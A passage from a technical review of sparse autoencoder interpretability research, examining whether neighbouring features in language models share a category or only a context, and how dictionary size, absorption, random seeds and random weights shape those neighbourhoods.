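Prieto and colleagues trace the mismatch to the artificial data. Words in real text come in large, loose groups, and a network can use this. To show how, they trained a small network on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They removed very common words such as prepositions, kept the 10,000 most frequent of the rest, and recorded which of these appeared in each stretch of 20 lines or paragraphs. Each sample is a list of 10,000 ones and zeros, with no word order or grammar. The network compresses the list into *m* numbers and rebuilds it. The features are the words themselves, so the researchers didn't need an SAE to estimate them.

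The network has tied weights, meaning that it uses the same direction **w**ᵢ to store word *i* and to read it back. Its reading for word *i* is

$$\hat f_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|\mathbf{w}_i\|^2 f_i+\sum_{j\neq i}(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}_j)\,f_j+b_i\Big)$$

The first term is the signal from the word itself. The sum is interference from the other words present, and *b*ᵢ is a constant called the bias. In the toy models interference is noise, but if the words that interfere with "album" are mostly words like "guitar", it is evidence that "album" is present too.

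Suppose "guitar" and "album" each have a direction with a squared length of 0.5, and the cosine between the two is 0.8. Their inner product is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. With no bias and no other words, the readings are as follows, compared with those for perpendicular directions of the same length:

| Words present | Correct readings | Overlapping directions | Perpendicular directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 and 1 | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
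| "Guitar" only | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.5 and 0 |

When both words are present, overlap nearly doubles the readings and cuts the total squared error from 0.50 to 0.02. When only "guitar" is present, overlap also produces a reading of 0.4 for "album", and the error rises from 0.25 to 0.41. Overlap therefore gives a lower average error if more than a quarter of the samples that contain either word contain both. Two perpendicular directions of full length would give no error, but their total squared length would be 2 instead of 1.

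The saving grows with the size of the group. In the extreme case, two words that always occur together can share one direction, each with a squared length of 0.5, and each supplies exactly the half of the reading that the other lacks. Prieto and colleagues derive the general rule for a network without a ReLU. If the data vary along no more than *m* independent directions, the best solution makes the interference on word *i* equal to

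$$(1-\|\mathbf{w}_i\|^2)\,f_i$$

which is precisely what the shortened direction leaves out. The squared lengths of all the directions then add up to *m*. A network that filters out interference instead needs a squared length of about 1 for every word. With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the totals are 200 and 10,000. Weight decay, a common training method that penalises large weights, therefore favours overlap.

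Real text only approximately satisfies the condition, so some interference remains harmful. The ReLU and a negative bias can remove much of it. Suppose a word's direction has a squared length of 1, the words that usually accompany it add 0.5 in total, and the bias is −0.5. The network's output for the word is then 1 when it appears with those other words, 0.5 when it appears alone, and 0 when only the other words appear. "Beatles" behaved somewhat like this in the trained network. The network could hardly recover it from its own direction alone, but the surrounding words improved the output in 81 per cent of the test samples that contained it.

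### Clusters and circles

The network's clusters of verbs, proper names and sports words appeared at 200 dimensions, weakened at 800 and came back when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. The evidence consists of two-dimensional maps of the directions, coloured by category. A language model assigned the categories and the researchers corrected them. Maps drawn with two other methods also showed clusters.

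The clusters fade as networks get larger, which supports their explanation that clustering saves space. If the clusters came from representing meaning better, they should persist, because a larger network should be able to represent words at least as well. In an experiment with 12 artificial features, correlated in a circle, the arrangement also depended on the space available. With fewer than 6 dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. With 6 to 10, it used the opposed pairs of the toy models, and with 12 it made every feature perpendicular to the rest. So the two theories describe the same kind of network with different amounts of space.

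The months behave like the artificial features. In Wikipedia, "January" occurs with "February" and "December" more often than with "August". Prieto and colleagues took the month directions from a network with 1,000 dimensions and plotted them along the two axes on which they varied most. The months formed a circle, and "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months they occur with. "December" therefore raised the reading for "Christmas", but the interference from all twelve months together nearly cancelled out.

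Words that the network reconstructed badly still fell into sensible clusters. It had learned which group they belonged to before it could tell them apart from other words in the group. This is a reason to be cautious about interpreting a feature's neighbours, since a model could place a concept near related concepts while representing little that is specific to it.

Unlike this network, a language model is also trained to predict the next word, so features that predict the same next words might share part of their directions even if they never occur together. Prieto and colleagues found similar clusters and circles in a two-layer transformer, the type of network used in language models, but they trained it to list the words it had seen so far, which again rewards remembering which words occur together.

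### From words to SAE features

Prieto and colleagues studied networks with tied weights, while most SAEs have separate weights for the encoder and decoder. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, show that the difference matters. They measure the interference between two features with unit-length directions as

$$I_{ij}=\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}_j)\times P(\text{both active})\times \mathrm{mean}(f_i f_j\mid\text{both active})$$

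Features that are never active together add nothing to this measure, even if their cosine is high. Costa and Tolooshams trained SAEs on activations from Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and varied the restrictions on the weights. With tied, unit-length weights and no bias, the pairs that interacted most ended up nearly perpendicular. With a bias or a separate encoder, some of these pairs kept clearly positive cosines. A separate encoder can learn to ignore a feature's neighbours when computing that feature's strength, so their decoder directions can overlap.

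Standard SAEs can therefore preserve the helpful kind of overlap. But the cosines between their features also depend on how the SAE is built.

A second argument connects SAEs to co-occurrence through their loss. Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, start from the topic models that Griffiths, Steyvers and Tenenbaum preferred for human word associations, in which the words of a document come from a mixture of themes. Girrbach and Akata replace the words with many small contributions to a document's embedding, each in the direction of one theme. Added together, they give

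$$\mathbf{x}=\sum_i a_i\mathbf{d}_i+\text{noise}$$

where *a*ᵢ is the total strength of theme *i* and can't be negative. The task is to work out the most probable strengths from **x**. Suppose that the noise has a normal distribution with variance σ², and that larger total strengths become exponentially less likely at a rate β. The most probable strengths are then those that minimise

$$\Big\|\mathbf{x}-\sum_i a_i\mathbf{d}_i\Big\|^2+2\sigma^2\beta\sum_i a_i$$

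This is the SAE loss with decoder directions of length 1 and λ equal to 2σ²β. Girrbach and Akata conclude that SAE features are better understood as themes than as separate mechanisms that a researcher can use to steer a model.

They also tested SAEs as topic models, using embeddings of reviews, tweets and news stories. After merging the features into 50 topics, they gave a language model five of a topic's leading words and one intruder from another topic. It identified the intruder 54 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for topics from the best of eight established topic models and 17 per cent for guessing. This is good evidence that SAEs can find themes in documents, but weaker evidence about the features in a language model, because an embedding of a whole document is bound to reflect its theme more than the activations at a single token do. The merging step also grouped features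 whose leading words had similar embeddings, which would itself make the topics more coherent.

The derivation assumes that themes are independent and doesn't constrain the angles between them, so by itself it predicts nothing about neighbours. But real themes often appear together, and if it helps for co-occurring features to overlap, themes that share documents should be neighbours. A feature for baking would lie near features for kitchen equipment and restaurant menus. Fish and lion, which share a category but fewer texts, should be further apart than their category suggests, unless something else connects them.

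### Neighbours that never meet

Other words can provide that connection. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied word embedding models, which learn one vector per word from co-occurrence alone. In these models, the inner product of two vectors approximates the words' pointwise mutual information. Psychologists apply the same correction to association norms, but here it is calculated from text counts and negative values are kept. For the names of months, the value depends almost entirely on how many months apart the two are. Karkada and colleagues prove that this pattern produces vectors whose components rise and fall as sine waves around the year, with the two largest components tracing a circle. The prediction also matched dense activations in large language models. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine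 Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other kinds of symmetry and recovers the circle of fifths from embeddings of musical chords.

Karkada and colleagues then removed every co-occurrence between two months from their Wikipedia counts. The month vectors, which excluded "May" because it has other meanings, still formed a circle in the correct order. Seasonal words carry enough information to put the months in order, since "ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Adding back a handful of seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but adding back words for numbers was not.

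Of these results, this one matters most for the distinction between association and category. "Bread" and "cake" could become neighbours without ever appearing in the same text, because both appear with "oven" and "slice". Co-occurrence can therefore produce categorical as well as associative closeness, so finding category members side by side would not rule it out as an explanation. However, the deletion experiment used word embeddings, and its result may not hold as well for SAE features.

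### A common cause

If features end up close together because of co-occurrence, their resemblance to human memory may have an ordinary explanation. People may associate bread with butter because they encounter them together, and a language model may give them overlapping directions because the words occur together in text. The model's features could then match human associations even if human memory and the model work in completely different ways.

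The early corpus study that Lin and colleagues describe gives some support to the human half of this explanation, because it found that associated words tended to appear together. But causation could also run the other way, since people who associate two words are more likely to write them together. The model would then learn human associations from the text. That would make the resemblance less of a coincidence, but it still wouldn't show that the model and the human mind share a mechanism.

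A deeper likeness would mean that people and models organise concepts similarly for reasons beyond the statistics of what they have encountered. For instance, they might generalise from the same experience in the same way, or need the same arrangement in order to reason. One could reasonably object that people may build much of their semantic memory from co-occurrence, making it part of the likeness rather than a rival explanation. However, a table of co-occurrence counts would share that likeness too, so a study of SAE features would have to find something the table lacks.

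The obvious statistical test is to see how much of the match remains after allowing for co-occurrence. Suppose that, across many word pairs, feature similarity correlates at 0.5 with human relatedness and at 0.7 with co-occurrence, and that human relatedness correlates at 0.6 with co-occurrence. The partial correlation between features and people is

$$\frac{0.5-0.7\times0.6}{\sqrt{(1-0.7^2)(1-0.6^2)}}\approx0.14$$

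so most of the apparent match would be due to co-occurrence. The remaining 0.14 would not prove a deeper likeness either. Counts from one corpus are an imperfect measure of what a model or a person has encountered, and an imperfect control leaves some of the common cause behind. The measure of co-occurrence should also include indirect links like those between the months, or category links will look like something extra.

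Pairs that are associated in text but not by people, or the reverse, would be more informative. In the network trained on Wikipedia, "barometric" and "inHg" (inches of mercury) helped to reconstruct "mbar" in every test sample that contained it. Few people without an interest in storms would associate these words. If feature neighbourhoods follow the text here, the common cause is the better explanation. Things that people know well but rarely write down would test the opposite case, where a match with people could not come from simple counts.

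Researchers could also test the common-cause explanation by retraining the model after removing both the direct and the indirect co-occurrences of a group of words from the text. If the explanation is right, the features for those words should end up farther apart. The month experiment shows how thorough the changes to the text would have to be.

Some geometry comes from what a task requires rather than from co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to say in which direction one American city lies from another, using each pair of cities only once so that no two cities were correlated. The network still learned something like a map, because the task required the coordinates. Accuracy fell from 98 to 93 per cent when the researchers kept only the directions that encoded the coordinates, and to 22 per cent when they removed only those directions. But Karkada and colleagues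 obtained a rough map of American states from co-occurrence alone, so we can't tell from the shape of a representation why a model has it.

Researchers could at least test whether a language model uses its neighbourhoods by running an experiment like the one on the city network. They would remove the component that a group of neighbouring features share and check whether the model became worse at tasks where people rely on relatedness, such as inferring that something true of robins is probably true of sparrows.

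## Do neighbouring features share a category or only a context?

If co-occurrence in text brings features together, most of a feature's neighbours should be things that appear in the same passages. Other members of its category should be nearby only if they appear among the same words. Of the best-known neighbourhoods, from Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, one fits this expectation and another fits it much less obviously.

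### Three neighbourhoods in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues measured closeness by cosine similarity and pooled the features of their three SAEs. They then drew two-dimensional maps of the surroundings of a few features. In their words, neighbours share "a related meaning or context", which leaves open which of the two it is. The neighbours of the Golden Gate Bridge feature that they and Anthropic list can be sorted by hand:

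| Neighbour | Shared place | Shared category |
|---|---|---|
| Alcatraz, the Presidio, Ghirardelli Square | San Francisco | Tourist attraction |
| Golden State Warriors, 1906 earthquake, the film *Vertigo* | San Francisco | None |
| Governor Gavin Newsom, Solano County | California | None |
| Lake Tahoe, Yosemite | California | Tourist attraction |
| Médoc wine region, Isle of Skye | None | Tourist attraction |

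Alcatraz shares both a category and a context with the bridge, so, like cat and dog, it can't show which matters more. The Warriors, the earthquake and *Vertigo* share only its location. Neither account mentions another bridge. The two neighbours that share only a category, Médoc and Skye, are farther away than Alcatraz and the Presidio. Context seems to matter more than category here, but the researchers chose these examples. They gave neither a complete list nor the cosines, so we can't calculate what proportion of the neighbours are associative.

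The way the SAE divides features may also explain the missing bridges. The smallest SAE has a general feature for transit infrastructure, which is active on bridges, tunnels and trains. Suppose the model represents each of two bridges as the sum of a shared "bridge" component and a component of its own, with all components perpendicular and equal in length. If each bridge's SAE feature contains the whole sum, the two features have a cosine of 0.5. If the SAE has a separate "bridge" feature, the features for the two bridges may contain only their own components, which would reduce their cosine to 0 even though the model represents the category equally well in both cases.

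Some neighbours are hardly separate concepts. One San Francisco feature in the smallest SAE corresponds to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest, so a neighbourhood that pools features from all three contains several versions of the same concept.

Around the immunology feature, the map had clusters for people with weak immune systems, colds and flu, immune responses, organs, and techniques such as vaccines. Colds and flu belong to the same category, while flu and vaccines are related by context, but all of these topics appear in the same medical texts. A cluster for legal and social immunity was farther away. It has little to do with influenza in either category or context, but it shares the word "immunity" and perhaps the idea of protection. Collins and Loftus proposed separate networks for word forms and concepts, so a neighbourhood that mixes the two isn't organised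 quite as they described.

The neighbours of the inner-conflict feature look more like variants of one idea. On the map, a region for balancing trade-offs lay next to one for opposing principles and legal conflict, with emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt farther away. Breakups and logical inconsistencies seldom come up in the same passage, yet both involve things that can't be reconciled. Of the three neighbourhoods, this one gives the best evidence that neighbours share a category. Even so, passages about either topic may use words such as "torn" and "contradict", and the month experiment by Karkada and colleagues showed that appearing with the same words can be enough to produce closeness.

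### Features active in the same passages

Li and colleagues tested the link between closeness and context on a much larger scale. They used an SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 41 active features per token. They counted a feature as active in a 256-token block if its strength exceeded 1, and took at most four blocks from each of the 50,000 documents. From these counts they calculated a co-activation score for every pair of features, then used spectral clustering to group features that had high scores with each other. When they asked for two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose group split roughly into one group for short messages and dialogue and another for long scientific papers.

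They compared these groups with the decoder directions in two ways. First, they clustered the features again by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions and calculated the adjusted mutual information between the two groupings, which is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance. Second, they trained a simple classifier to predict a feature's co-activation group from its decoder direction, and tested it on a held-out fifth of the features. Of the five measures of co-activation they tried, phi gave the best match in both tests. With phi, the mutual information was 954 standard deviations above the level expected from shuffled group labels, and the classifier's result was 74 standard deviations above the level expected from random directions.

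These numbers show that the link exists, but they don't measure how strong it is. With 16,000 features, chance results vary so little that even a weak link is many standard deviations away from them. Li and colleagues plot the mutual information without stating its values in the text, but a rough calculation shows that it could be low. Suppose both methods split the features into two equal groups. Shuffling the labels would give scores with a standard deviation of about 0.00006, so a result 954 standard deviations above chance would be a score of only about 0.06. Two groupings with that score agree on about 64 per cent of features, compared with 50 per cent by chance. With ten equal groups, the score would be about 0.16.

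The choice of statistic also inflates the figure. The same 64 per cent agreement would be only about 37 standard deviations from chance if measured as a plain proportion. This calculation illustrates the effect but doesn't estimate what Li and colleagues found, because their groups may not have been equal.

Their method can't separate association from category either. A block of 256 tokens can hold most of a recipe, so features for bread, butter and cake could all be active in it. Groups as broad as code and prose reflect the type of document more than any relation between concepts.

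The link between cosine and phi for individual neighbours was weaker in layer 0 than in layer 12. Many features in early layers stand for single tokens, so closeness in those layers may depend more on the words themselves than on the surrounding passage.

### The search for analogies

A cosine measures the strength of a link and not its kind. Li and colleagues therefore also looked for analogies, which would reveal the kind. If a model represents "capital of" as a direction, the step from a country to its capital should always be about the same:

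$$\mathbf{d}_{\text{Vienna}}-\mathbf{d}_{\text{Austria}}\approx\mathbf{d}_{\text{Bern}}-\mathbf{d}_{\text{Switzerland}}$$

The four points then form a parallelogram. Li and colleagues clustered the differences between pairs of decoder directions. They expected one cluster for each relation but found mostly noise.

To find out why, Li and colleagues examined Gemma's dense activations for groups of four words with known relations. Most of these groups were also far from forming parallelograms, partly because of irrelevant properties such as word length ("Switzerland" is much longer than the other three names). Removing such properties with linear discriminant analysis greatly improved the parallelograms, but some improvement was inevitable because the method uses the correct relations to decide which directions to keep. The result also concerns activations rather than SAE features, and there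 is still no good evidence that a particular kind of link between SAE features corresponds to a particular direction.

### How strong is the link to meaning?

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives a more useful measure of strength, based on 136 SAEs for several small language models. For each feature, a language model wrote a description based on the passages where the feature was most active, and another model turned the description into a vector. Zhang and Wang then compared the similarity of the descriptions with the cosine of the decoder directions for 95,206 pairs of features. The rank correlation was 0.42, so decoder cosine accounts for about 18% (0.42²) of the variation in the ranks. The correlation was positive in 130 of the 136 SAEs.

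Some of the looseness in the correlation must come from the descriptions, which are often vague or wrong. The correlation also doesn't show whether neighbouring features share a category or only a context. Descriptions of a bread feature and a butter feature could be similar because both are foods or because both appear in passages about breakfast. No people rated the pairs, either.

Features can be related without being neighbours. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) examined features for informal language that several languages share. At layer 9 of the model, these features' decoder directions had a mean cosine of 0.065, compared with 0.0007 among randomly chosen features. Because 0.065 is still low, few of these features are likely to be each other's nearest neighbours, and a researcher who looked only at neighbour lists could miss that they are related.

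### Neighbours that can replace each other

Members of a category can often replace each other in a sentence. *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* (2026) defines category similarity partly by this interchangeability, and contrasts it with the relation between things that play different roles in the same scene, such as coffee and mug. Two features that have similar decoder directions but are active on different tokens might therefore belong to the same category.

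Zhang and Wang found a good candidate pair of features in an SAE for Pythia-160M. One feature is active on "the", and the other on possessives such as "whose". Both kinds of word are determiners, which fill the same slot before a noun. The features' decoder directions have a cosine of 0.74. In a sample of text, one was active 316 times and the other 57 times, but both were active on the same token only 7 times. Zhang and Wang then added each direction to the model's activations where neither feature was active. Each raised the model's score for "aim" as the next word in most of 18 prompts, and the two sets of effects had a cosine of 0.94.

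Such pairs are fairly common, as 21.5 per cent of pairs with closely aligned decoder directions were active at largely separate places in the text. Activity on the same tokens therefore can't explain their similarity, although the features may still be active in the same passages. However, Zhang and Wang regard the determiner pair as a fault in the SAE, which has divided one direction between two features according to context. On that view, the two features are parts of one concept rather than members of a category.

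*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) seems to point the other way. Among feature pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, the cosine accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in how similarly the two features were active. But each pair consisted of one feature from each of two GPT-2 SAEs, so a high cosine often meant that both SAEs had found the same feature. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that for two features of one SAE, the cosine alone doesn't show whether they are active on the same tokens or whether one affects the other.

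Neighbours can also be alike in ways unrelated to their subject. In *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026) calculated how widely the influence on a feature's activation is spread across the preceding text. The value is 0 bits if a single token has all the influence and 3 bits if eight tokens share it equally. For six features from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the ten nearest neighbours of each tended to have similar values. Six features is a small sample, but if the pattern holds, features for single words tend to have other single-word features near them, whatever the words mean.

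### Clusters of decoder directions

Researchers can avoid choosing the starting points by clustering all of an SAE's decoder directions at once. In SAEs for GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, the clustering method HDBSCAN finds one group of features for compass directions and another for days of the week, which also includes "yesterday". These groups are as tidy as the categories in a psychology experiment, though days of the week also appear in similar contexts. A third group contains features for different uses of the word "side", so shared word forms matter here, as they did for "immunity".

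However, HDBSCAN treats any feature outside a dense group as noise. It discarded more than 90 per cent of the features at every layer of Gemma-2-2B and about 65 per cent at the best layer of GPT-2 Small, so the tidy clusters are a poor guide to the typical feature.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measures how much the features in a cluster have in common. For Mistral-7B, a larger open model, it links decoder directions whose cosine similarity is at least 0.5 and treats each connected set as a cluster, while for GPT-2 it uses spectral clustering. It counts the dimensions needed to capture 80 per cent of the variation within each cluster with more than three members. The median cluster had 1.67 members per dimension in Mistral-7B and 2.18 in GPT-2. Equally spaced directions would give between 1.25 and 1.5, so the shared structure in Mistral-7B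 is modest. The measurement does not show what the shared dimensions represent.

Even features that share a context may not be close together. Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, represented each GPT-2 Small feature as a network of the tokens that appear near its strong activations. When they grouped features with similar networks, they found families for punctuation, particular languages and scripts, and code templates, all of which clustering by cosine similarity had missed. They tested the method on an artificial corpus and present it as a proof of concept.

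In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) started instead with 1,448 concepts that people had sorted into 53 categories, such as mammals and food. For each concept, they retrieved Gemma-2-2B features whose automatic descriptions resembled the concept's name, and then mapped the features' decoder directions. Features for food and for electronic devices were mixed together in the early layers but more clearly separated in the later ones, which is consistent with organisation by category.

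The pattern was less clear at a finer scale. One small group contained sugar and honey, which are both sweet foods, and bee, which is related to honey by association. A search for "fox" returned features for Fox News, and their nearest neighbour was wolf, which resembles the animal but is unrelated to the television channel. The evidence consists of a few maps and examples, with no measure of how well the features match the categories. The Fox News result also shows that selecting features by their descriptions is risky.

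### Opposites

Opposites such as "day" and "night" were the most common kind of answer in the American association norms. If feature neighbourhoods followed human association, "happy" should be near "sad". If the model instead represented mood as a scale from negative to positive, the features for the two words should point in opposite directions.

In the SAEs that Google released for Gemma-2-2B, neither is generally true. For 20 pairs of opposites at layers 10 and 20, the average cosine similarity was close to that of random pairs. This is evidence against a match with human association, but it isn't decisive because the sample is small, the features were chosen by their automatically generated descriptions, and an average near zero could hide some pairs that are close and others that point in opposing directions.

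The pairs with the most extreme cosines are even harder to explain by meaning. The closest pair of features at layer 10 had a cosine of 0.92, but the description of one was about outdoor weather and the other about scientific data analysis. The most opposed pair, at −0.99, was a feature for "Great" in titles and one for questions about measurements. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) gives a possible reason, which is that features active on a large share of tokens tend to form pairs with nearly opposite directions, together representing the two ends of one line. If the strange pairs are of this type, descriptions based on a few passages may have missed what the features do.

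Features with similar meanings can also have low cosines. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes a method that adds a feature's direction to a language model's activations and has the model put the feature into words. The method produced "lessons learned" for one feature and "lessons" for another, though their cosine was only 0.09. Reversing either direction produced "lesson plan", which is related to lessons but not their opposite. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often related features are far apart.

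### A direct test

None of these studies separates the two relations, because things of the same kind usually share contexts as well. A regression could do so by predicting the cosine of each pair of features from several measures at once:

$$\cos(\mathbf{d}_A,\mathbf{d}_B)=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{association}+\beta_2\,\text{category}+\beta_3\,\text{co-occurrence}+\text{error}$$

Association could come from Small World of Words, averaged over both directions because cosine is symmetric. Category could come from property norms or from SimLex-999, whose human ratings isolate this kind of similarity. Co-occurrence should again include indirect links. Each coefficient then shows how much one measure adds with the others held constant. If β₂ were clearly positive, pairs such as bread and cake would be closer than their shared contexts predict. If only β₃ were positive, the neighbourhoods would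 reflect only co-occurrence in the text.

The word pairs need careful selection, because association and co-occurrence tend to be correlated. If their correlation is 0.7 and neither overlaps with any other predictor, the variance of β₁ is almost twice what it would be if they were uncorrelated (1/(1 − 0.7²) ≈ 1.96). Pairs such as king–crown and fish–lion would again help separate association from category. Two hundred concepts yield 19,900 pairs, but these aren't independent, because each concept appears in 199 of them. Shuffling the concepts' names and repeating the regression many times would give a fairer estimate of how often chance alone would produce a similar result.

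Matching concepts to features would probably be the hardest part. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them in their largest SAE. For San Francisco, researchers would have to choose among eleven features. They should fix a rule before they look at any cosines, such as taking the feature most selectively active on the concept's name. They should also control for word frequency and for how much of the preceding text each feature depends on.

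As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run this regression on SAE features. Bolik and colleagues come closest, but they compare human categories with the overlap of active features rather than with decoder cosines. The older *Word Embeddings Inherently Recover the Conceptual Organization of the Human Mind* (2020) compares clusters in human association data with clusters in word embeddings. In that study, the two agreed better when only strong associations were counted, by 11 per cent for adjectives and 22 per cent for nouns. A similar comparison for SAE features would also need the co-occurrence control.

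## Are neighbourhoods a property of the model or of the method?

Every SAE neighbourhood described so far came from an SAE with its own size, sparsity and random starting weights. Changing these would have produced a different dictionary from the same model, and possibly different neighbours for the same concept. If neighbourhoods are a property of the model, they should persist despite such changes.

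### Dictionary size and feature splitting

In a larger dictionary, several narrow features often replace one broad feature. Researchers call this feature splitting. Bussmann and Leask give an example from GPT-2 Small in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*. An SAE with 768 features had a single feature for weekdays, while an SAE with 49,152 had separate features for Monday, Tuesday and so on. The direction of the weekday feature was roughly the average of the directions for the individual days. The smaller SAE had no separate Monday feature, so it had no set of neighbours for Monday.

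Larger SAEs also find features that smaller ones miss. When Bussmann and Leask doubled the dictionary from 768 features to 1,536, 657 of the larger SAE's features had no cosine similarity above 0.7 with any feature in the smaller one. They added these to the smaller SAE one at a time, and 628 of them improved its reconstruction. One was active on "make sure". Its nearest neighbour in the smaller SAE, with a cosine similarity of only 0.35, was a feature for "suggest", "note" and "report".

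*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* argues that no dictionary size gives a set of features that is unique, complete and indivisible. Larger SAEs combine concepts as well as splitting them. Three colours and three shapes need only six features, but a large SAE may learn nine combinations, such as "blue square", so that each object activates one feature instead of two. If the colour and shape directions are all perpendicular and equally long, the six features have cosines of 0 with one another, but "blue square" has a cosine of 0.5 with both "blue circle" and "red square". The larger SAE therefore has neighbourhoods that the smaller one lacks, even though the model is the same.

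The researchers looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the 49,152-feature one. The second SAE used about four parts per direction and accounted for 55 per cent of the directions' variance. It split a feature for Einstein into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Features that share parts will tend to be neighbours, much as concepts in property norms are similar when people list the same properties for both, although few people would list "starts with E" as a property of Einstein.

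### Absorption

Absorption is a failure in which a specific feature activates in place of a more general feature that should also activate. Suppose a model represents a robin as the sum of a "bird" direction and a "robin" direction, perpendicular and each of length 1. An SAE could use one feature for each direction, with a total strength of 2, or a single feature pointing halfway between them, with a strength of about 1.41. The single feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty, so training favours it if robins are common enough to get their own feature. The general bird feature then does not activate on robins.

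Absorption moves two measures of closeness in opposite directions. The cosine between the bird and robin features rises from 0 to 0.71, but their co-activation falls because they are no longer active together. If the SAE absorbs sparrows too, the robin and sparrow features have a cosine of 0.5, which they would not have had without absorption. And if penguins are too rare to have their own feature, the bird feature stays active on them, which makes a penguin look like a better example of a bird than a robin does.

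Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, followed one case through SAEs of different sizes. They used an embedding model, which turns a whole text into a single vector. The table shows how often the feature for "begins with *a*" was active when it should have been:

| Features in the SAE | *ah-* | *ab-* | *ap-* | *as-* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
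| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle SAE, separate features for *ab-*, *ap-* and *as-* covered most of the missing cases, and each contained some of the "a" direction. The general feature recovered in the largest SAE. The dip also disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs as many active features as the largest, so dictionary size was not the only cause.

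### The random seed

An SAE's random starting weights depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds and paired up their features one to one. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Two SAEs for Pythia-160M with about 33,000 features each shared 42 per cent of them. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model, SAEs with 131,000 features shared 30 per cent. Even with nine seeds, about 35 per cent of the features in a Pythia SAE appeared in none of the others. Some of these had accurate descriptions, so they weren't all noise.

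The overlap fell with larger dictionaries and more active features, and rose with longer training. SAEs with an ordinary sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features on each token. Earlier work on smaller SAEs for GPT-2, including *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), found that more than 90 per cent of features were shared.

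Neighbour lists could be less stable than single features, because both features in a pair have to reappear. If each had an independent 42 per cent chance of reappearing, both would reappear only 18 per cent of the time. The angle between them can also change, since a match at a cosine of 0.7 allows each direction to turn by about 45 degrees. But Paulo and Belrose compared features, not neighbourhoods, and neighbours may well often be stable or unstable together.

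Researchers at Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that all the SAEs in Google's public collection for Gemma 2 started from the same random seed. Much of the evidence on Gemma's neighbourhoods comes from this collection, so agreement between its SAEs doesn't show that the neighbourhoods would persist with a different seed.

### Encoder or decoder?

Researchers usually compare decoder vectors, but they could also compare encoder vectors, which determine when features are active. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) measured the cosine between each feature's encoder and decoder vectors. For SAEs on Gemma-2-9B, the average was about 0.8 in most layers and about 0.55 in early ones. For SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, it was well below the Gemma values at every depth.

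A feature's encoder and decoder vectors can have different neighbours even when the cosine between them is high. Suppose two features' decoder vectors are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5. To detect one feature without picking up the other, each encoder vector has to be perpendicular to the other feature's decoder vector. In a plane, this puts the encoder vectors 120 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.5, although each still has a cosine of 0.87 with its own feature's decoder vector.

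Real SAEs seem to partly follow this arrangement. When Costa and Tolooshams used a separate encoder, pairs of features that were often and strongly active together still had overlapping decoder directions, but each feature's encoder vector was nearly perpendicular to the other's decoder direction.

### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how much of an SAE's apparent success depends on learning its directions. They trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with either the encoder or the decoder fixed at random values. In a third version, the decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

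In one comparison, a normal SAE accounted for 85 per cent of the variance in the activations and the version with limited movement for 79 per cent. The figure was 58 per cent with a fully random decoder and 60 per cent with a fully random encoder. Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model describe each feature and tested how well the description predicted when the feature was active. The accuracy was 0.90 for a normal SAE and 0.88 for the version with limited movement.

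The close match comes mostly from the version with limited movement, which is not really random. A cosine of 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees, so two that start perpendicular could end up only 16 degrees apart. The fully random decoder is more informative about neighbourhoods because its features are neighbours essentially by chance. At one setting, the best single feature in an SAE with this decoder identified concepts such as sentiment or language as accurately as the best one in a normal SAE (0.70 for both). Good scores for individual features therefore can't show that their neighbourhoods are meaningful.

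Korznikov and colleagues also noticed that decoder directions stay near their starting points in ordinary training. If this is generally true, some of a feature's neighbours may be left over from random initialization, which would help explain the seed results.

### When neighbours are pieces of one concept

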